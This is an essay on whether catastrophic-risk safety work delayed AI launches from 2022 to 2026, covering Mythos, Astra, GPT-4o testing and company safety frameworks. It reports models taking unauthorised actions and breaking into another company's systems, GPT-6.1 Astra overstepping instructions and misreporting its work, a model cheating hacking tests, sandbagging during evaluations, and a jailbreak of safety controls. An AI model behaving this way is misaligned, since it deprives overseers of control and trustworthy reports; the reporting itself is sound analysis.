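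The public got a model of this class, Fable 5, on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. It shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, a new version for selected users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes the main safeguard, which passes requests for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the system would also divert some legitimate scientific and security work.

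A restriction on particular uses replaced the nine-week delay. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Penn had no clear timeline for admitting more people.

Anthropic held Mythos back worldwide for 63 days. Weighted by the share of the world's population they affected, the delays to ChatGPT in Italy, Bard in the EU and Meta's AI training total about 20 days, less than a third as much. This comparison slightly overstates the Mythos delay, because Anthropic kept selling its Opus models throughout and never gave a release date that Mythos then missed. If ordinary preparations would have lasted until early May anyway, the hacking risk accounts for about five weeks of the wait.

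It is also unclear whether Anthropic saw this as a catastrophic risk. The system card discusses biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concludes that catastrophic risks from Mythos remain low. A footnote adds that the company's framework did not require the decision. The case still belongs with catastrophic-risk work because a single attack on such widely used software could do so much damage.

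### Two delays that came from the White House

Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government intervened. On 10 June someone published a technique on X that allegedly got round the model's safety controls. On 12 June the White House used national security powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, the order covered Anthropic's foreign-born employees, so the company had to switch off both models for every customer. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws.

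Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the government eased the restrictions about three weeks after the order. Anthropic had therefore offered the public a Mythos-class model for three days in the first eleven weeks after it announced Mythos.

OpenAI had also planned to launch GPT-5.6 in June, but the White House asked it to wait because of similar concerns, and the company agreed. Officials tested the model and talked to OpenAI's executives, and OpenAI released it on 9 July. The company said this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

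As in the European privacy cases, the pressure in these two cases came from outside the company. They show that fear of large-scale harm can stop a launch, but not that a company's own catastrophic-risk staff can stop one. They are far bigger than most of the privacy cases. Italy's order took ChatGPT offline in one country for about four weeks, while the American order took Anthropic's two best models offline everywhere for nearly as long.

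OpenAI's complaint is useful evidence on step 3, the claim that companies get rid of costly work. Meta protested similarly when the Irish regulator asked it to pause its AI training over privacy. Both companies objected to a delay that someone else had requested, and the reason for it, cyberattacks in OpenAI's case and privacy in Meta's, made little difference.

### Astra

OpenAI gave a fuller account of Astra than any company had given of a delayed model, in three posts over 25 days.

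In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of them, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, while it made its research systems more secure. OpenAI's tests of Astra then led it to announce, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Earlier OpenAI models had reached the level below, "High".

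| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July to August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work with it that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, along with many tasks involving Astra |
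| 28 August | Restarted the large run, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| Early September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Only some of these holds delayed the launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the large run was for future versions of Astra. Stopping it therefore delayed later models instead. The two-week pause did delay Astra's launch. In Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026), a spokesperson said the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" because everything had stopped after the July incident and OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

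OpenAI had not published a launch date, so a few weeks is the best available estimate of the delay. The company had an obvious interest in looking careful that summer, but its account has some outside support. In early August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

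OpenAI paused Astra's training, and not just its launch, because the model could be dangerous before release. The company distinguished between criminals using Astra and Astra taking unauthorised actions of its own, and pointed out that the second could happen inside the company. By August 2026, work on AI systems acting against their developers' intentions was interrupting the training of a model due out within weeks, though critics in 2023 could assume that such work was about the distant future.

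The safeguards also changed the product. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, previously OpenAI's best model. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises that they could cheat on by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Some of the improvement came from long-running alignment work, so OpenAI would probably have achieved part of it without any delay.

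OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says these measures came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that the new monitoring, which checks a model's reasoning and actions, needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI also limited access to Astra's full hacking capabilities at first to a small group of testers, including the US government, even though it regards cybersecurity customers as a critical source of revenue, Forlini reported. The ordinary version would sometimes refuse or interrupt legitimate work. This restriction outlasted the delay, so the length of the delay doesn't capture the full effect of the safety work.

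In the same summer, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during tests. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting certain security criteria.

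That feature freeze is a more ordinary product delay than a hold on a famous model, and may be more revealing. Step 1 of the critique is that work on near-term harms gets in the way of product teams. In this case, fear of uncontrolled models got in their way, although some of the engineers moved to privacy work, which also protects present users.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the two companies' pauses "a good first step" in an interview with Fortune (2026). But he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

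### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

A critic could say that OpenAI let catastrophic-risk tests block launches only because it expected its models to pass. GPT-6.1 Astra did not pass.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and people expected it to run ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool. It was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

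Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back, and that it was less honest about what it had done. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on both.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against step 2 than Mythos or the Astra delay. The company had set a launch month and finished or nearly finished the product, then dropped it over a named test result. Counting cyber misuse as a present harm would reclassify Mythos, GPT-5.6 and part of the Astra delay, but GPT-6.1 Astra would still count as a catastrophic-risk case, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is the basic concern of alignment research.

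The decision might still have been as much about quality as about safety. A company that pays for an AI agent to reorganise its files does not want the agent to open other applications and then give a false account of it. OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to withhold such a product even if nobody there had worried about a catastrophe. But Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, which is harder to explain by a wish to satisfy customers.

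The cancellation also made customers wait only about a month longer than planned for an improved Astra, or up to two months, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have appeared. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and stayed on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

A month's delay matters more in 2026 than it did when OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, because the company now releases models more often. It released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models later that month. If a new model is the company's best for only about eight weeks, a four-week delay is half as long as that period. But a company that releases models this often can also cancel one without leaving a long gap.

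### Anthropic's pauses in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced several delays at once, and news coverage tended to conflate them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to the public release of the company's latest model. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement, in which the six weeks apply to the pretraining of a model that does not exist yet.

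Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. It wants the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Separately, Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because the classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson quotes Amodei on this but doesn't name the models or give new dates. The pause attracted less attention than the six weeks, but it is better evidence against step 2 because it affected models that Anthropic had been about to sell.

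Anthropic also restricts its own use of its models. It limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the process of AI systems helping to build better ones, and would not by itself stop Anthropic from selling the model on the first day.

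### Six weeks, or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the model used by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He thought this estimate was slightly too low.

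Both figures can be right because they measure different things. One training run starts six weeks later, but Anthropic's researchers continue other work that makes AI more capable during that time, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

For customers, the delay is probably closer to six weeks than to 2 to 3 days. If pretraining starts six weeks late and each later stage takes as long as planned, the product arrives six weeks late. Anthropic could shorten the delay by adding computing power or cutting later stages. The 2 to 3 days is not an estimate of the launch delay, but it suggests that a company can lose weeks of sales to a delay that gives everyone else only a few extra days to prepare.

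The 14-day wait takes no product away from customers, but Lifland expects it to slow AI development more than the training delay would. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

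Product delay is the right measure for step 2, which is about how much safety work disrupts launches, but it is a poor measure of how much that work achieves. A company could accept long delays that do little for safety, or adopt a useful limit on its own research that no customer would notice.

Some of the people most worried about catastrophic risk thought Anthropic had given up far too little. Häggström had earlier compared the company to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and offering to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He supposed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 84 days, and by less if research continued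 in the meantime.

Häggström had defended catastrophic-risk work against the charge that it distracts from present harms, yet his complaint closely resembles the one Calo made in 2023. Both think that companies choose precautions that demand little sacrifice, but they disagree about which precautions would be serious.

Outsiders cannot easily check that the pretraining delay is real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. A shortage of computing power or a wish for good publicity could also explain such an announcement. Another reader answered that Anthropic was making other sacrifices for caution, mainly by moving researchers. Amodei said that dozens of technical staff had already moved from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others,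 including several senior leaders, were following (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

Investors did not seem to think that the six-week delay would seriously damage the business. Anthropic had joined the stock market earlier that month, and its shares rose by about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

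## Launches where catastrophic-risk testing gave way to the schedule

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's test results. In 2024 the company had set a launch date for GPT-4o and then compressed its catastrophic-risk tests into one week to meet that date. The GPT-4o launch was one of several cases from 2022 to 2025 in which a company did not wait for a safety review, test or report.

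| Product | What the company skipped, shortened or published late | Company's reply | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | Approval by a joint safety board | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then confirmed it | Strange behaviour towards users |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Catastrophic-risk tests, done in one week | The week was enough, though "squeezed" | None |
| o3, 2025 | Testing time, cut from months to days | Automation makes tests faster | None |
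| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | The model card | Google tested the model before release, and the card was "forthcoming" | None |

### GPT-4 in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and according to Microsoft, a model that reaches them needs a review before its first release or its use in a product. The review includes a search for unnoticed capabilities.

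In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, described the test to The New York Times two months later. He said some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

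Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this. He said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a review had approved it.

Microsoft's denial lasted until April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* recounts the magazine's finding that Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach had been "kind of completely ignored".

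Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the test. He also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4 when it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey. Both incidents contributed to the distrust that led to his brief dismissal in 2023.

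The known harm is minor. Fortune (2023) quoted a researcher who had found a complaint on a Microsoft website, apparently from November 2022. The complaint seemed to describe the same erratic behaviour that embarrassed Microsoft when the Bing chatbot was released more widely three months later. It may not have been about GPT-4, because Microsoft said in 2023 that its chatbot tests in India had used earlier models. Semafor noted at the time that Microsoft had not initially disclosed those tests or what it learned from them.

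None of these accounts mentions a deadline, so the claim that Microsoft skipped the review to save time is an inference. Nobody has said how long the review would have taken, either. But the test affects how to interpret GPT-4's long wait for release, because some people in India were probably using the model without knowing it while OpenAI was still making it safer.

### One week for GPT-4o

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a "preparedness" team to test its models for catastrophic risks, which it defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first big chance to apply the new testing procedure.

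The Washington Post's 2024 report on the launch (reprinted in the Sun Journal) relied on three anonymous people familiar with the matter. They said that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

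A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests. But he conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. OpenAI also held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features at first to continue its safety work, so the case counts as both a restriction and an overruled objection.

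In the weeks before the launch, the team prepared for the rush by rehearsing the tests and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reads the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them. Rehearsals can speed up the tests, but they do little to help the advisers work out what an unexpected result means.

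In April the team had also agreed on a fallback plan with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan makes the party invitation look less reckless. It also means that a bad result would probably have changed which model OpenAI launched, but not the launch date.

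GPT-4o was also tested outside that week. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had access to snapshots of the model for several months before the launch. The two accounts are compatible because the outside testers examined unfinished versions over months, while the preparedness team ran its formal evaluations in a week.

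Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass the tests, and the Post reported no dangerous test results and no harm from the launch. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 came from a later update to GPT-4o, and longer testing for biological weapons or hacking risks would not have prevented it.

GPT-4o was probably not the only product for which OpenAI rushed safety work. William Saunders, a former research engineer at the company, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He left three months before the GPT-4o launch, so his remark must refer mainly to earlier products.

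### Shorter tests and worse tests

A year after GPT-4o, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time again. GPT-4 had undergone six months of tests, but testers had only days to evaluate o3, a new model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources. One tester called the approach "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

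The comparison exaggerates the drop, because OpenAI spent only part of GPT-4's six months on tests for dangerous capabilities. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the time it saved through automation.

Automation can save a lot of time on some tests. In its report on o3, OpenAI describes using a program to judge whether the model's answers broke the company's rules on subjects such as hateful content and illicit advice. A person who reads one answer a minute would need about 167 hours, more than four working weeks, to check 10,000 answers. Software can do it within hours, and the test is no worse if the software's judgements are as accurate as a person's.

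More seriously, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models but had done so only for older, less capable ones. Someone who wants to misuse a model may train it further on specialised material, such as biology papers, to make it more useful for building a weapon. To find out how dangerous the result would be, testers have to do the same, which takes custom data and outside experts. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a result for a specially trained GPT-4o on one biological task but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires this kind of training, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

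This omission is the best evidence that testing got worse, because faster software cannot make up for a skipped test. But OpenAI ran such a test a few months later, on the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Outsiders could retrain that model themselves, which made the test harder to skip.

Windows Central, summarising the same Financial Times report, noted that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. A one-week test would have missed them. Later testers could find similar problems faster by starting with those already found, but that experience helps less with an ability that no previous model had.

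A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", which are versions of a model still in development. This saves time because testers can start before the model is finished, but they could miss a dangerous skill added in the last stage of training. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The risk depends on how much training came after the test, which outsiders usually cannot find out.

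Testers also have more to check than they did in 2022. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report for one of its newest models, covers whether the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. A model that can do this may look safe in a test that would have revealed dangerous abilities in GPT-4, so even a test as long as GPT-4's could be less reliable now.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and other late reports

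In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without publishing a model card (Google's version of a system card). The card was still missing on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the delay appeared to break several promises.

In July 2023, Google pledged at the White House to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. Each report was supposed to cover safety evaluations, including as much of the testing for dangerous capabilities as Google could responsibly publish. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

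A Google spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that the card was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not say whether Google had submitted the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

A late report is weaker evidence than a shortened test that testing gave way to the schedule. If Google's reply is accurate, it finished its tests on time and only published the report late. Nolan and Kahn reported no harm from the delay. But outsiders had to rely on Google's own account of the tests while the public was already using the model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that nobody would bring a car or plane to market first and look into its safety later.

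Under the 2023 pledge, the missing card had to cover fairness and bias as well as dangerous capabilities. Google's delay therefore doesn't show that it treated catastrophic-risk work any better or worse than work on present harms.

Other companies had similar problems that spring. OpenAI published its system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after releasing the tool. Critics complained that Meta's safety report on its Llama 4 models was short and lacked detail. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that companies that cannot keep such basic promises "are clearly releasing models too quickly". He may be right, but a company could also publish late because it assigned too few people to write the report.

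### How to count a delay that never happened

GPT-4o is the clearest of these cases, and it can support either side. The compressed tests and the fallback plan show that testing threatened the May launch date, which counts against step 2 of the critique. But GPT-4o launched on time, so a critic can say that the tests did not delay it.

Kokotajlo's experience supports the critic. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 70%, so he had good reason to want strong safety procedures. He told The New York Times that OpenAI's procedures, including the joint board with Microsoft, rarely seemed to slow anything down. His evidence covers 2022 to April 2024, before the delays of 2026.

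But the critique also depends on a difference between the two kinds of work, which these cases don't show. If catastrophic-risk tests cause little delay because managers shorten them, many bias reviews cause little delay for the same reason. Senior managers wanted to launch both Google's Bard in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4o a year later, and staff who objected could not stop them. Google's decision was more serious because its reviewers had examined Bard and recommended blocking it, while nobody has reported that OpenAI's testers found GPT-4o too dangerous to release.

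Companies may have an economic reason to cut catastrophic-risk tests more than tests for present harms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the market gives companies some incentive to prevent accidents that hurt their own customers, but too little to prevent catastrophes that mostly hurt other people. A race for market share further distorts what AI developers spend on safety. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the article makes a case for insurance. The argument fits GPT-4o well enough, but it doesn't explain Bard, whose bad advice on diving or landing a plane would have hurt Google's own users.

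### Testing and release dates in 2026

The best-documented cases of testing giving way to the schedule are from 2022 to 2025. In 2026 OpenAI delayed two releases, GPT-5.6 and Astra. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that only "trusted partners" could use GPT-5.6 during the assessment that the US government had requested. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic the day before OpenAI announced the Astra delay, demanding more information about their security practices.

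OpenAI therefore faced outside pressure in both cases. When its testers asked for more time in 2024, they could cite only the company's voluntary promises to the White House.

Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, and independent outside testing. This kind of information was missing when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. The report gives only its month of publication, so it doesn't establish whether it was available on launch day.

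xAI's plans leave the least room for long tests. On 28 June 2026 Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.5 had entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla. He also said that xAI intended to release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year (Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026)). Grok 4.5 was out by 21 July, at most 23 days after the announcement. If each new model had six months of tests, as GPT-4 did, xAI would have about six models in testing at any time. A monthly schedule makes it tempting to cut tests short, though it is not evidence that xAI has done so.

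It may take years to find out whether companies cut tests short in 2026. The public learned about GPT-4o's week of testing within months because employees talked to a newspaper. But Microsoft initially denied using GPT-4 in India and confirmed it only more than three years after the test.

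## Whether frontier safety frameworks caused the delays

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, five months before it compressed GPT-4o's formal tests into a week. A company with a written policy can still rush its tests, and it can also hold back a model that the policy would let it release. So the fact that companies had frameworks when they delayed models in 2026 doesn't show that the frameworks caused the delays.

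The cause of the delays matters for step 2 of the critique, the claim that catastrophic-risk work does little to delay current launches. If a written rule required a delay, the next model with the same abilities should face the same delay, whoever runs the company, whereas executives who chose a delay can choose differently when a rival is ahead.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most here because these companies build the leading models.

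### From a test to a decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that might help someone make a biological weapon goes through five steps.

1. **Capability test.** OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined criminal could get out of it. It can add slower tests, such as trials with outside experts.
2. **Threshold.** Staff compare the results with two written levels. A model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It is "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents.
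3. **Safeguards.** A High model needs protection against theft, and safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.
4. **Decision.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads one report on the model's abilities and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
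5. **Publication.** OpenAI publishes the test results and its reasons for releasing the model, and may leave out sensitive details.

A delay can arise at the third step if the safeguards are not ready when the model is. People make judgements throughout the process. For example, the advisory group weighs a high test score against other evidence, so the score alone does not put a model over a threshold.

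| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
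| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Main disclosure | A risk report every three to six months | Results and reasons at each major release | Information to governments about serious unmitigated risks |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who make the final decision also run the business.

The frameworks leave out most present harms by design. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Software that unfairly refuses loans would fail several of these criteria. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because it didn't fit the criteria, and said it would deal with political manipulation through other policies. A bias reviewer at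 OpenAI therefore has no threshold in the framework to cite.

### What the policies say about halting

OpenAI's wording is the strictest of the three. Once a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can end the halt by writing down which protections would be good enough, though a separate clause requires protections that keep the risk low during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, pointed out that the 2025 version had not yet specified the Critical safeguards and controls.

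In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic must delay until it can do the same. In any other situation, the company "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision open.

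Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached a threshold cannot be released to outside users until the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires this "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". The framework has no clause ordering a halt, and training can continue as long as the company judges the model's security adequate. The policy could therefore delay a launch but would seldom interrupt the work before it.

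### What changes if a rival is careless

All three policies let a competitor's behaviour affect the decision. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

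When Google DeepMind assesses a model, it considers the extra risk from release to be probably low if similarly capable rival models are already available with few safeguards. Its policy does not require it to announce that it relied on this argument, or to keep its safeguards stronger than its rivals'.

Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with an attack, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 50%. OpenAI could argue that attackers will use the rival's model anyway and lower its own requirement to 70%, but it would have to admit this publicly. Google DeepMind could cite the same rival to justify a release without saying so publicly.

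Anthropic sets more procedural requirements for this argument than Google DeepMind does. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already pose, Anthropic must explain the comparison with its competitors in the risk report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

These clauses make it hard to predict a delay from a test result. Two models with the same score could get different decisions because another company released something between the two decisions.

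### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was simpler. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic admits of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It publishes its own safety plans in a roadmap whose goals are "not hard commitments". In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and began working towards outside reviews of them.

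The company's reason was that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Google DeepMind similarly thinks some of its own safeguards would achieve much less if other companies did not adopt them.

This is a serious argument, but it is convenient for Anthropic. The company acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. It gave up a burdensome promise before that promise had forced it to stop. This is roughly what step 3 of the critique would predict, except that the company weakened its catastrophic-risk work.

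The companies have a better case for keeping the technical details flexible. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its teams towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones, so in 2024 it changed the interval to six months. It also concluded that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, since nobody can know in advance which protections will work. A detailed rule written in 2023 could have required staff to spend weeks on a test that no longer measured anything useful.

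But a company can be flexible about its methods and still commit firmly to pausing. For example, it could promise to pause until an outside reviewer accepted its safety argument, without specifying what form the argument must take. Anthropic submits some risk reports to outside reviewers, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

Weaker wording did not lead to fewer delays. Anthropic withheld Mythos six weeks after removing the commitment, and in November it postponed pretraining its next model. The July version of the policy probably did not require that postponement. Amodei described the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence that no competitor was close seems unlikely.

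Some pauses also did not result from the company's formal risk assessment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing down Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Yet Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

### Claude Opus 4 and the cost of being ready

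Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger protections, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, though it had not established this. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the release of a model past the threshold once the ASL-3 protections were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that they were enough.

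The protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against model theft. They took work to build, and the classifiers need computing power for as long as the model is on sale, but there is no public evidence that they made Anthropic miss a launch date.

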